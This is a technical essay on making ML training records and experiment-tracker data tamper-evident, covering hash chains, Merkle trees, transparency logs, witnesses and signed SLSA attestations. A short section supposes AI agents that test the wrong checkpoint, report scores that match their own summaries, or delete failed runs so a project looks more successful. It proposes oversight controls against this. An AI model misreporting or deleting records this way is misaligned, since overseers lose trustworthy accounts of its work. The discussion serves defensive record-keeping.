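MLflow's flaws need public announcements because anyone can inspect its code and each team has to install its own updates. A hosted service can repair its servers without customers having to do anything, so it has less need to announce flaws. This list therefore doesn't show that MLflow is less secure than its competitors. How much these flaws matter for an older run depends on which version the server was running, whether outsiders could reach it, and how long each flaw went unfixed there.

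### AI agents that run experiments

AI agents can now launch training jobs, read the results and choose the next experiment. Most will need to write to a tracker, as any training script does. The concern is that one agent may run the experiment, log the score and write the summary that people read. If it tests the wrong checkpoint, as some agents did in *RECLAIM*, the tracker and the summary will show the same score, so comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

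Such errors are harder to notice when there are many runs. Few people would look through all 1,445 trials in the study of governed experimentation, though they might look through forty. An agent told to tidy a project might also delete failed runs as clutter, which would make the project look much more successful than it was.

PolicyLayer's *delete_run* describes a connector that already lets agents delete MLflow runs. PolicyLayer labels this a critical risk and warns that "there is no undo", but it also notes on the same page that MLflow can recover the run. The risk is therefore smaller than the label suggests, as long as nobody purges deleted runs soon afterwards. MLflow's own connector for AI assistants is narrower and works with traces.

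None of this requires a special theory of AI behavior. People also log wrong scores and delete embarrassing runs, and the same precautions help with both:

- Give each agent its own account, so that its entries are distinguishable from those of the engineers.
- Let it log runs but not delete them.
- Run the final evaluation as a separate job, under an account the agent can't use, and have that job log the score.

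The last precaution is the most valuable because the score then comes from another system instead of the agent's own report. This only works if the agent can't change the evaluation code or the test data.

### The end of Neptune's hosted service

Even a careful team can lose all its records if the company hosting them closes the service. Neptune (2025) announced its sale to OpenAI on December 3, 2025, and the same day gave hosted customers about three months to export their data and move elsewhere. It stopped accepting new customers, ended automatic renewals and promised refunds for unused time. It also said it would not pass customers' content to OpenAI.

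Customers had to export their records to keep them. Neptune provided an export program and, over the following weeks, published guides for moving to other trackers, including Comet, ZenML and Lightning AI, the last of them on February 17, 2026. On February 11, it published instructions for exporting the model registry from the older version of Neptune, so a team that exported in December and didn't check again may have missed the registry.

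Neptune had planned to shut down at 10 a.m. Pacific time on March 5 but did so 18 hours later, at 12:00 UTC on March 6, according to its *Service shutdown overview*. It then permanently deleted all remaining hosted data, including runs, metrics, logs, uploaded files and dashboards. Links to Neptune runs in papers and model documentation no longer led to the records. Engineers who had logged runs offline could no longer upload them, because the upload command had no server to contact.

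Teams that ran Neptune on their own machines had more time. According to Neptune's *FAQ*, existing installations would keep working as long as their license keys were valid. But Neptune planned to end official support for them and remove the installation files on March 8. After that, a team with a valid key could still read its records but would have trouble rebuilding the server if the hardware failed.

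Three months is reasonable for a team that still uses its tracker every day, but far too short for a project that ended two years earlier, whose engineers have left and whose account nobody monitors. Outsiders often need the records of such projects, since models can stay in use long after their developers have moved on.

Before Neptune shut down in March 2026, a recipient who doubted a team's copy of a run could ask to see the same run on Neptune's servers, which the team didn't control. The team's exported copy is now usually the only one, so even if the export was perfect, a recipient will need other evidence that nobody has edited it since.

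### W&B's new owner and MLMD's uncertain future

W&B also changed owners, with much less disruption. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, agreed to buy it in March 2025 and later completed the purchase. On September 30, 2026, W&B moved its sign-in page to a CoreWeave address. According to W&B, users kept their accounts, projects and data, and the old address redirects to the new one "through the transition". Customers with private servers saw no change.

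The redirects keep existing links working for now, but W&B's announcement gives no end date for the transition. A paper or attestation that refers to a W&B run should therefore include the run's ID and artifact digests as well as its web address.

The purchase can also reduce the independent evidence available to a recipient. If the example team trained on CoreWeave's machines and logged to W&B, the cluster's job history and the tracker's run record now come from the same company instead of two unrelated ones. That is no reason to suspect either record, and both are still outside the team's control. But the two records are no longer fully independent evidence of whether the hosting company itself altered something.

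The risk for MLMD is that other software may replace it. In November 2025, HumairAK (2025) proposed in *feat(backend): Replace MLMD with KFP Server APIs* that Kubeflow Pipelines store its step records in the pipeline server's own database instead of MLMD, which would remove two services that teams have to run. The proposal was still open in June 2026. It targeted a side branch of the code, and changes to the web interface had to follow before it could be merged into the main version.

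MLMD therefore remained in use. NewReleases' *github kubeflow/pipelines 2.16.1* lists a fix for duplicate MLMD entries in a 2026 release, and Kubeflow's documentation for version 26.03 still describes MLMD as the metadata store for pipelines. Kubeflow had already removed MLMD from another component, apparently its model registry, in version 1.11.

In the proposal, HumairAK left the transfer of existing MLMD data to a later change, and another contributor replied that a migration path would be critical for existing users. A separate review, produced with an AI model, found that the new code let users update a task after its run had finished, although the design forbade this. The review rated the problem critical and suggested a check to prevent it. Teams that adopt the new system should test whether the released version includes that check.

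Routine upgrades can cause losses too. Upgrading to Kubeflow Pipelines 2.15 makes a database change that the software can't reverse, so Kubeflow strongly advises a backup first. MLflow also advises a backup, because some of its database upgrades can stop halfway and leave a mixture of old and new structures.

### Retention periods and exports

A team first has to decide how long it needs its records. If it expects customers to use a model for three years and wants another two years for complaints or investigations, it needs to keep the records for five years after release. A cleanup that purges every run 30 days after deletion meets this requirement only if nobody can delete a released model's run. Since `mlflow gc` doesn't check the model registry, the team should compare the list of deleted runs with its registered models before each cleanup.

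Storage costs are rarely a reason to discard the metadata. At 50 bytes per value, the example's 3,000-step loss curve takes up about 150 kilobytes, while the six checkpoints take up 84 gigabytes. The team could reduce that to 28 gigabytes by keeping only the finished weights and the checkpoint from step 1,500, which the restarted run used as its input. It should delete the other four through the storage service rather than purge the runs, because purging a run also deletes its metadata. A note in the record should give the deletion date and the digests of the deleted files.

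Exports protect against both edits and service closures if the team makes them early enough. The team should make the first export immediately after training, before anyone has a reason to change the results. It should include the full history of each metric, the failed and deleted runs, and the files or their digests. Later exports should not overwrite it, because an export made after an edit may contain no evidence of the original record. With exports from January and June, for example, the team can see whether a parameter changed or a metric gained a value, and roughly when.

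The copies should be in storage that neither the account that runs training nor the tracker's administrator can alter. In a company, the security or records department might control this storage. A team of three may have nobody suitable, but it can leave a copy with a customer or another outside party. Some storage services can also block deletion of a file until a set date.

Exports also need to be tested. Someone who didn't work on the model should try to answer a few questions from the exported files alone, such as which data the run used, where its starting weights came from and what the validation loss was at step 2,500. Neptune's customers had three months to find out what their exports lacked. A team that runs this test once a year can fix a faulty export while the original record still exists.

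## Making later changes detectable

A record is tamper-evident if someone else can detect a later change to it, even though the change is still possible. Developers of ordinary software can, in principle, regenerate a build log by rebuilding the program. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), nobody can recreate a training record this way, because repeated training may give different weights. So if someone changes the example team's validation loss from 1.9 to 1.6, evidence of the change has to come from something that existed before the edit.

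### Audit logs kept by the operator

The weakest measure is an audit log kept by the tracker's own operator. It helps detect a colleague's edits to a run but does little against the operator, who can edit the log too. It can also fail without anyone intending harm.

OpenAI keeps an audit log for customers of its API platform, which records events such as the creation of an access key. In November 2025, it split one large service into smaller ones. One of these lacked a setting needed to publish audit events, so it dropped its events for about three months. A second fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of events. It learned of the problem from customers on February 19, 2026, and deployed a fix two hours and 17 minutes after opening the incident.

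The fault affected 18 types of event. OpenAI rebuilt some entries from other data, but it permanently lost the details of who made each change and from which network address. For six types of update, it could recover only the latest change to each item. A customer investigating a suspicious key could therefore learn that the key existed but not who had created it. OpenAI suggested that customers consult their own logs for the period.

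A gap like this looks the same as a month without edits. A team that relies on an audit log can test it by making one harmless edit every day and checking that the log records it.

### A digest of the finished record

The team can also export the finished record, compute its SHA-256 digest and give the digest to a customer or another outsider. This is called committing to the record. If the recipient later recomputes the digest from the record, any edit made since the commitment will cause a mismatch. If the team keeps the only copy of the digest beside the record, whoever edits the record can also replace the digest.

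The team and the recipient must hash the same bytes. If one export writes the loss as 1.9 and the next as 1.90, or lists the metrics in a different order, the digests will differ and the recipient might suspect tampering, even though the content is the same. The team therefore needs a canonical serialization, a set of rules that always turns the same content into the same bytes. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends this to reduce false rejections of valid files.

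In the example, the rules could require one entry per line, field names in alphabetical order, times in UTC and a fixed number of digits for each metric. They also have to cover unusual values such as "NaN" (not a number), which the loss can become when training goes wrong. Standard JSON, a common format for such exports, cannot represent NaN as a number. The team should keep the rules and the export program with the record, because a recipient may need them years later.

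A single digest shows that something changed but not which entry. To check the digest, the recipient needs the whole record, including any parts the team would prefer to keep confidential.

### Hash chains

A hash chain commits to a record as it grows. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the classic form:

C*ᵢ* = H(C*ᵢ*₋₁ ‖ X*ᵢ*)

Here Xᵢ is the new entry, H is a cryptographic hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each value depends on every entry so far, so if someone edits, removes or swaps an entry, every later value in the chain changes.

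If the example run logs 20 metrics at each of its 3,000 steps, it produces 60,000 entries (ignoring the restart for now). Someone with access to all of them could edit one and recompute the rest of the chain in about a second. The edit can be detected only if an outsider already holds a later value from the original chain. Detecting that entries were cut from the end likewise requires an outsider to hold a value from the missing part, because a shortened chain is still valid.

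Chains are also slow to check in very large logs. To prove that an entry belongs to the chain, the team must supply a hash for every later entry. Crosby and Wallach calculate that such a proof could take up 800 megabytes for a log of 80 million events, compared with about 3 kilobytes for their own tree-based design. In the example, the proof would contain about 30,000 hashes on average, or just under a megabyte. A chain is therefore adequate for one run that a recipient will see in full, but a tree is more useful if a company logs all its runs together or wants to show an outsider one entry without the others.

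### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines one version for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The hash of an entry is H(0x00 ‖ entry), and the hash of a pair is H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right). The different first bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

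The table shows a tree with only four entries. Someone has changed the third, the validation loss, from 1.9 to 1.6.

| Hash | Computed from | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| A | Entry 1, training loss | Same |
| B | Entry 2, learning rate | Same |
| C | Entry 3, validation loss | Different |
| D | Entry 4, rows read | Same |
| E | A and B | Same |
| F | C and D | Different |
| Root | E and F | Different |

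A recipient who holds the original root can check the validation loss without seeing the other three entries. The team sends the loss entry with hashes D and E, which together are called an inclusion proof. The recipient computes C from the entry, F from C and D, and the root from E and F. If the result matches the original root, the entry was in the tree.

With 60,000 entries, the tree has 16 levels above the entries, because 60,000 lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). An inclusion proof contains at most one hash per level, so with 32-byte hashes it is at most 512 bytes.

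Some proofs are shorter because the tree isn't full. Under the rule in *RFC 9162*, the left side takes the largest power of two below the total, here 32,768 entries, and the remaining 27,232 are divided the same way. The last 32 entries are only 11 levels below the root. The validation loss at step 3,000 is one of them, so editing it changes 12 of the tree's 119,999 hashes, including the root.

The extra work is negligible. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core. At that rate, 60,000 entries would take about 34 seconds.

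However, inclusion proofs can leak information. In the small example, the recipient receives D, the hash of a row count. If the entry's other fields are predictable, the recipient can hash every plausible count until one matches D. The team can prevent this by adding a long random value to each entry and revealing it only with that entry.

### Late metrics and resumed runs

Teams often have good reasons to add to a record after training. If someone runs a new benchmark on the finished weights in March, the team appends the score as entry 60,001 and computes a new root. It can give the recipient a consistency proof, a short list of hashes which shows that the new tree begins with the old tree's 60,000 entries. According to Laurie and colleagues, the proof needs at most one more hash than the number of levels, so here it takes up at most 544 bytes.

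The team should make corrections the same way, by appending an entry that identifies the mistake and gives the right value. This also makes back-dated metrics, which MLflow allows, detectable, because a score logged in March will come after the last entry covered by the original root, even if its timestamp is earlier.

The restart in the example needs no special treatment either. The 1,700 steps before the crash produce 34,000 entries and the 1,500 steps after it produce 30,000, so the total of 64,000 still fits in 16 levels. The first entry after the restart should record why the run restarted, the digest of the checkpoint and the last root from before the crash.

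If the restarted run has its own tree, the team can link the two trees. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording how developers build models, links trees by including the root of an earlier tree in the root of the next. A recipient with only the second tree would then see that it refers to an earlier one.

### Write-once storage

Hashes can show that a record has changed, but restoring it requires a copy in write-once storage, which lets users add data but not alter or delete it. Merkle trees suit such storage because each part of the tree stops changing once it is full, so the team can write hashes out in order as training proceeds.

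This protects the record against a careless colleague or a stolen training account, but the recipient must still trust the people who run the storage. Crosby and Wallach warned in their conference slides that the security of write-only appliances depends on their correct operation. An administrator could also fill a second store with a tidier history and give the recipient access to that store instead.

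### Trusted timestamps

A timestamp authority is a service that receives only the digest of a record, adds the current time and signs the two together. The signed timestamp is evidence that a record with that digest existed by that time, whatever dates the record contains.

Two recent papers acknowledge that they lack such evidence. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) relies on Git history to show that the research plans came before the data, but notes that the author's own machine set the dates. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second the researchers froze their plan, but the time is recorded only in their private repository. They also published the plan's SHA-256 digest. Readers can use it to check a copy of the plan, and it shows that the plan existed by the time the paper appeared, but not that it existed before the experiments.

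Crosby and Wallach describe a service that prints the latest root of its tree in a newspaper after every round. A document that is in the new tree but not in the previous one must have arrived between the two printings.

Timestamps don't stop a team from preparing alternative records. The example team could get genuine timestamps for two records on the same day, one with a loss of 1.9 and one with 1.6, and later show only the one it prefers. Outsiders can rule this out only if they can see everything the team has committed to.

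### Transparency logs and witnesses

A transparency log is a shared, append-only log that outsiders can check. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) gives the example of Go, a programming language whose log stores the digests of all its modules (packages of code). An attacker who releases a malicious version of a module cannot hide its entry.

The example team can submit the root of its record to such a log and keep the 60,000 entries private. Each submission should identify the run and use the same signing key, so that anyone who looks can find a second root for the same run. Two unlabeled hashes would appear unrelated.

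The log's operator could still help the team cheat by keeping two versions of the log, and showing an auditor the one with a loss of 1.9 and a customer the one with 1.6. Each version is a valid Merkle tree, so every inclusion proof succeeds. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can get around their checks this way, and conclude that users have to treat the log as a trusted third party. The auditor and the customer could detect this by comparing roots, but they may not know of each other.

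Witnesses make that comparison for them. A witness is an independent party that remembers the latest root it has seen from each log. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* works as follows:

1. The log's operator sends the witness its new root and size, with a consistency proof from the last version that the witness signed.
2. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof.
3. If both are valid, the witness saves the new root, then signs it with the current time.
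4. If the proof fails, the witness must refuse to sign. It may keep the request as possible evidence of misconduct.

A witness that has signed the auditor's version can't honestly sign the customer's, because no consistency proof connects them. The operator might instead show each version to a different witness, so users should require signatures from several witnesses on a fixed list. If they require three signatures from a list of five, any two groups of three share at least one witness, and that witness would have to cheat by signing both versions. If they require four, the groups share at least three witnesses, all of which would have to cheat. This works only if the auditor and the customer use the same list.

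Witnesses don't check whether the entries are accurate, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* emphasizes, so they would sign a log that contained a false loss value or two conflicting records of one run. Other people, usually called monitors, have to read the entries to find such problems. The witness protocol still has no agreed way for monitors to get the signed roots they need, so a log might show them an outdated version.

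Somebody has to do this checking. Crosby and Wallach argue that an operator who knows nobody will ever audit a commitment can tamper freely with the entries it covers.

### Rekor and SCITT

Rekor is the public transparency log run by Sigstore. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned version on October 10, 2025, and Sigstore's *Releases* lists support for witnesses in an update a month later. Sigstore had intended to make version 2 the default but has since decided to keep its public service on version 1 "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 requires changes to the programs that use Rekor, as will the coming move to quantum-resistant signatures, so staying on version 1 may spare users some disruption.

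Version 2 is already running for those who choose it, and it makes monitoring much easier. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the company wanted to detect entries that others had made under its software-release identity. That identity has no email address or fixed key, so version 1 could not search for it, and NVIDIA would have had to read every entry. Its scan ran about 50 times slower than the log grew. Version 2 supplies entries in bulk, and a single process can keep up.

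A team that chooses version 2 of Rekor needs a separate timestamp authority, because the log no longer returns a signed time. The team also has to store its own signed statements and inclusion proofs, because Rekor doesn't keep the statements and Sigstore discourages using the log to generate proofs later.

Independent witnesses are still scarce. The network described on transparency.dev had 15 devices held by trusted custodians, but one team, TrustFabric, operated it. According to transparency.dev, TrustFabric was also running test witnesses on cloud servers while it prepared one for production. Before relying on a log entry, a recipient should check which witnesses signed the root and who runs them.

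The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, is working on a more general system called SCITT. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) describes how parties can register signed statements about artifacts with a transparency service. The IETF published the final version as a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026.

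Other parts are unfinished. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists a standard programming interface awaiting publication and a receipt format due for a decision on December 17, 2026. It also lists dozens of related drafts. One describes a log that a team keeps locally while sending out signed roots, and another covers criteria fixed before an evaluation run. Both would suit training records, but neither is an official working group document.

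### Committing once or at intervals

A commitment protects only what is already in the record, so anyone with access can change the record without detection until the first commitment. If each step in the example takes 30 seconds, training lasts 25 hours without a crash. The table shows how the time available for undetected changes depends on how often the team commits.

| When the team commits | Number of commitments | Longest time an entry stays unprotected |
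|---|---|---|
| Once, after training | 1 | 25 hours, plus any delay |
| With every saved checkpoint | 6 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Every 100 steps | 30 | 50 minutes |
| Every step | 3,000 | 30 seconds |

Frequent commitments also force anyone who wants to alter the record to do so before knowing how the run will turn out. If the only commitment comes at the end, someone can look at the whole loss curve and remove an embarrassing spike, whereas a commitment every 100 steps leaves less than an hour to decide. The commitment at step 1,700 also prevents the team from later presenting the crashed run and its restart as one uninterrupted run.

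Thirty roots take less than a kilobyte, so they are easy to store. Rekor's second version takes a few seconds to accept an entry, which is fast enough for a commitment every 100 steps. Committing at every step would add little and would burden a public service.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training, commits to the weights as well as the metrics. It combines the checkpoints from each pass over the data under one Merkle root and keeps only the parts it later selects for checking. In the paper's example, one pass takes about eight hours at a batch size of 256. A team could commit to its weights once per pass and to its metrics more often.

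The team should also commit at fixed times, even when it has no new values. If the launch software sends a root every hour, a missing root shows that the job, the logger or the connection has stopped. OpenAI's customers had no such signal when their audit events disappeared.

### Registering runs before they start

None of these methods can show that an entry was true when the team committed to it. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious client can insert garbage into a tamper-evident log. A Merkle tree will also preserve a wrong learning rate if that is what the script logged, and it cannot reveal a run that nobody logged.

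Registering runs in advance partly solves the second problem. Before each run, the team commits to an entry that contains the run ID, the code commit, the digest of the input manifest, the settings, the planned number of steps and the results it will report. If the team registers 40 runs and later presents three, a recipient can ask what happened to the other 37.

The team could hide some registrations, so each one should have a number and include the digest of the one before. A registration numbered 38 then implies that there are 37 earlier ones. In another method, from Crosby and Wallach, the team marks certain entries and the tree's hashes include the marks. The log's operator can then return all the marked entries with a proof that none is missing. If the team marks every registration, a recipient can get the full list without seeing the metrics, but the list would omit any registration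 the team failed to mark.

*OVIG* (2026), a protocol for verifying training, requires commitments to the starting model, data, optimizer, random seeds, data order and learning-rate schedule before training begins. Together, these determine which rows the model sees at every step. This suits a job with a settled plan, but as *SciCheck* points out, researchers doing exploratory work are often still looking for the right settings. For an exploratory run, the team can register the starting settings and append an entry whenever it changes one.

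A registration is useful only if it can be shown to predate the runs. *TypedCSIP* (2026) registered its plan on the Open Science Framework, a website that timestamps registrations and keeps earlier versions. It derived its random seeds from the digest of an older registration, which prevented favorable seeds from being picked after the results were known. But those seeds could have been computed and tried before the new plan was registered, so they don't show when the runs took place.

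*Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) closes that gap with a randomness beacon, a public service that publishes an unpredictable value every 30 seconds. The researchers registered their protocol on OSF, then derived every seed from a value the beacon published afterward. Nobody could have known the seeds before that value was published, so any run that used them must have come later. The example team could choose its data order this way. But the logged seed would still be a reported value, and a recipient would have to repeat some of the training to confirm that the team had used it.

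People can also depart from a registered plan. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), researchers deposited their protocol and decision rules before generating the seeds for 60 training runs, and an outside archive kept snapshots. They planned to evaluate the models only after all 60 runs had finished, but the software evaluated each one as soon as it was ready, so they saw results before they corrected a number in the list of runs and reached their verdict. Some records of their machine checks are also missing. The paper discloses all this, and readers can compare what happened with the archived plan, but registration did not enforce the plan or preserve the missing files.

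A dishonest team can also train in secret until something works, then register the successful settings and repeat the run. A cluster can make this harder by rejecting any training job that lacks a registration receipt. The team would then need other machines for its secret attempts, unless it runs the cluster and can switch the rule off.

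## Turning a run record into a signed attestation

A recipient who holds an early root of the example team's record can detect later edits to the record. But a root doesn't identify who vouches for the record, and it contains too little information for a company's deployment software to act on. For both purposes, the team has to turn the record into an attestation that other people's tools can read.

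Attestations usually use the format from in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about the steps that produce software. SLSA recommends in-toto statements for carrying its provenance fields. Converting the example run's record takes eight steps.

1. Close the run. Wait until every upload has finished, end the run in the tracker and take away the training account's write access.
2. Export the whole record to one file, including the full history of each metric, and compute the file's SHA-256 digest.
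3. Resolve every reference to a strong digest. Replace paths, ETags, model names and MLflow's eight-character digests with SHA-256 digests from the team's manifests, and replace branch names with commits.
4. Map the values to SLSA's fields. Leave anything that has no field, such as the loss curve, in the exported file.
5. Wrap the fields in an in-toto statement, which ties them to the digests of the finished weights.
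6. Sign the statement.
7. Publish the signed statement in a transparency log, or only its digest if the contents are confidential.
8. Store the signed statement, the log's proof and the exported record with the model.

Resolving the references takes the most care. Suppose MLflow holds only a path to the training data. If the team computes a digest of the file at that path a month after training, the statement will identify the file as it was that day, which may not be what the training code read. A manifest written before training avoids this problem. Without one, the team should either leave out the dataset's digest or include it with the date it was computed.

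The statement should list only strong digests. The in-toto *Statement layer specification* allows a statement to list several digests for one file, and a checker treats the file as a match if any of them agrees. If the example team lists an MD5 digest beside the SHA-256 digest, and the recipient's software accepts MD5, a supplier who has prepared two files with the same MD5 digest can swap one for the other. File names don't prevent this, because in-toto matches files by digest alone.

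### Signing and storing the statement

DevGuard, a software-security project, compares an attestation to a letter in an envelope, with the in-toto statement as the letter. The envelope uses the DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope) format and holds the statement's exact bytes in encoded form, a label for the content type, and one or more signatures. The recipient checks the signature against the stored bytes, so it doesn't matter whether another program would write the same fields in a different order. The exported record still needs fixed serialization rules if a regenerated copy is to match the digest in the statement.

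The team could sign with a long-lived private key, but anyone who stole it could sign false statements until somebody noticed. With Sigstore, the signer instead logs in with an existing identity, such as a company account or a cluster's service account, and receives a certificate that lasts only minutes. The signing tool signs the statement with a temporary key, records the signature in a transparency log and discards the key.

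CoSAI recommends OMS, a model-signing specification that works with either method. OMS uses one signed manifest for all of a model's files, because with separate signatures a tokenizer from one version could end up beside weights from another. The signature is stored in its own file, so the team doesn't have to change the format of the weights. NVIDIA has shipped an OMS signature with every model it has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025. These signatures support integrity claims, but when CoSAI approved its guidance in September 2025, support for signed provenance was still a goal for a later release of the OMS software. A team may therefore need a separate provenance statement that refers to the same files.

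CoSAI also advises producers to sign as early as possible. An insider could replace the weights between the end of training and publication, and a signature made at publication would cover the replacement. CoSAI therefore suggests one attestation from the training process and another at publication. If the digests differ, the recipient knows the weights changed between the two.

### A statement for the example run

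Each SLSA statement describes one execution, so the crash and restart require two statements. The first has the step-1,500 checkpoint as its subject and lists the base model, the data and the code as dependencies. The second covers the restart and the finished weights. The copy below omits two fixed format identifiers and shortens the digests.

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "final/model.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c..."}}
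  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "tag:example-team,2026:fine-tune-v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "command": "python train.py --config ft.yaml --steps 3000 --resume"
      },
      "internalParameters": {"machines": 4, "gpusPerMachine": 8},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "code", "digest": {"gitCommit": "41d7..."}},
        {"name": "data-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "c03a..."}},
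        {"name": "checkpoint-1500", "digest": {"sha256": "77be..."}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "tag:example-team,2026:training-cluster"},
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "job-5127-attempt-2",
        "startedOn": "2026-11-03T08:10:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-11-03T20:40:00Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "mlflow-run-export", "digest": {"sha256": "e518..."}}
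      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Whether each value is reported or observed depends on who supplied it. The table assumes that the orchestrator computes the digests itself and signs the statement.

| Field | Where the value comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | The orchestrator hashes the file after the job ends | Observed |
| Build type | The orchestrator's template for the job | Observed |
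| Command | The request that launched the job | Observed, but only as a request |
| Machines and GPUs | The scheduler | Observed |
| Code | The launcher commits the folder before training starts | Observed |
| Data manifest | The orchestrator hashes the read-only input folder | Observed |
| Checkpoint | The orchestrator hashes the file before mounting it | Observed |
| Builder | The signer's own configuration | Neither; the recipient compares it with the signing key |
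| Job identifier and times | The scheduler | Observed |
| MLflow export | The orchestrator hashes the exported file | Digest observed, most of the contents reported |

If the training script supplied the same digests, they would all be reported values, but the statement would look the same. The producer should therefore use its definition of the build type to document the source of each field, since recipients already need that definition to interpret the parameters.

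The last row matters most for a tracker's data. The MLflow export contains the validation loss of 1.9. The signed statement makes any later change to the export detectable, but it does not show that the signer observed the loss. If the team wants a signed score, a separate evaluation job can produce a different kind of statement about the same weights.

The base model doesn't appear in this statement. A recipient finds it by looking for the statement that has the checkpoint's digest as its subject. The team must publish both statements, or the model will seem to begin with an unexplained checkpoint.

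### Choosing the signer

Four parties could sign the example's statement, and the same text would deserve a different degree of trust from each.

| Signer | What a valid signature shows | Who could sign a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer | A particular person or account approved these bytes | The engineer, or anyone who controls that account |
| The training job | Code with access to the job's key produced the statement | Anyone who can change the script or a package it imports |
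| The tracking server | The server held this record when it signed | The server's administrators or an intruder; training code can also submit false values for an honest server to sign |
| The orchestrator | The platform launched this command with these inputs and collected these outputs | The platform's administrators or an intruder |

The engineer's signature is useful for accountability, as in the claim "I reviewed this model and approved its release", which no machine can make. It is weaker evidence of provenance, because an engineer usually knows which data the run used only from the record that the statement summarizes.

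A signature from the training job often gives less assurance than the engineer's, even though it seems like more direct evidence. The job runs the team's script and every package the script imports, and any of this code may be able to read the signing key. The tracking server keeps its key away from this code, so its signature can prove that a value has not changed since the server received it. However, the server cannot check whether the learning rate it received was the one the job used.

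The orchestrator is best placed to record the command, the inputs and the outputs, so it is the right signer for provenance if the recipient trusts the people who run it. In the example, those people are the team itself, unless the team rents a cluster whose operator signs the statements.

A team can use more than one signer. The orchestrator can sign the provenance, an evaluation service can sign the score, and a manager can sign the decision to release. An attacker would then have to compromise three identities instead of one to forge the whole set.

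Even with the best choice of signer, a valid signature shows only that a configured signer produced the payload, not that the payload includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*). Kainan and Hershman propose signing statements about AI agents' work, with each statement citing the session's log by location and digest, much as the example cites its MLflow export. Signing a statement doesn't stop anyone from deleting it, they add, so a team needs copies outside the signer's control.

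### Why SLSA keeps keys away from the build

SLSA's Build levels differ mainly in how hard it is to forge provenance. Level 1 requires only provenance that the platform generates automatically, which SLSA describes as trivial to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform signs the provenance, so forging it requires a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. At Level 3, forging it requires exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond most adversaries. According to OWASP's conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, most teams that say "SLSA" mean Level 2, and signing moves outside the build job only at Level 3.

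The reason for the move is that build steps are arbitrary code. If the example job kept its signing key in an environment variable, a malicious package imported by `train.py` could copy the key, and the package's author could then sign statements for models that the cluster never trained. If the key stays in the control plane, which the training code can't reach, the package might still damage the weights, but it could not alter the commit, the data manifest or the command in the statement.

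Level 3 therefore forbids user-defined steps from accessing the key. It also requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and to give each a fresh environment. In the example, the restarted job could not read a checkpoint left on a machine's local disk. The orchestrator would have to copy the checkpoint in as an input, and could then record the link between the two runs, which trackers often lack.

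Manual intervention is harder to accommodate. Level 3 platforms must not open services that let someone influence a build remotely unless the provenance records every interaction as an external parameter. An engineer who connects to the running job at step 2,200 and halves the learning rate would break this rule unless the platform recorded the change. Many training clusters let engineers open a terminal on a running machine, so they would need new controls to claim Level 3.

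From Level 2, the platform itself must obtain all the required fields except the output digests, so good key management is not enough for a tracker fed by training code. A service that copied the learning rate and command from MLflow into a statement and signed it would be signing the tenant's claims, even if its key were in a secure hardware module. The external parameters should instead come from the launch request, with the MLflow record attached as a byproduct.

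If a hosted service launches the job but the team's own GPU machines supply part of the provenance, SLSA's requirements apply to both. Signing on the hosted service would not protect values that the training code can change on a GPU machine before the service receives them.

### AIBoMGen and signed bills of materials

A training platform can obtain observed values by preventing users from running their own code. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental platform that does this. Users upload a dataset, a model and settings through a restricted interface. A worker then trains the model in a container, computes SHA-256 digests of the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto record that links them. It also signs a bill of materials, an inventory of the components and data behind a product, in the standard CycloneDX format.

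AIBoMGen supports only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression on tables and images. The example's team could not have added its uncommitted row filter there, but the team also could not have trained its model. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this restriction because code running on the worker could bypass the recording or falsify the inventory.

They measured the overhead on a single machine with one consumer GPU. Generating the bill of materials took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231, which is 3% of the shorter time and 0.2% of the longer. The test varied the number of passes over the data but not the size of the files. Larger files take longer to hash, but the half-minute or so for the example's weights would still be negligible beside a day of training.

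The platform's signatures let a verifier detect changes to any recorded file. However, Vandendriessche and colleagues note that poisoned or biased data would still pass if its format were valid. An attacker who escaped from the container could also interfere with training, and a stolen platform key would undermine every bill of materials, because the prototype signs them all with one key pair. The prototype also cannot automatically link bills of materials, so it could not yet connect the example's crashed run to its restart.

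Other tools write the inventory after training. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe ALOHA, which builds one from the metadata of models on Hugging Face. It assumes that the metadata reflects how the developer trained the model, and signing the inventory would not verify this. AICert, another system they review, uses a security chip to tie the settings, data digests and output weights to a measured machine. It also restricts what users can run, because it allows fine-tuning only in a predefined container.

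### Atlas

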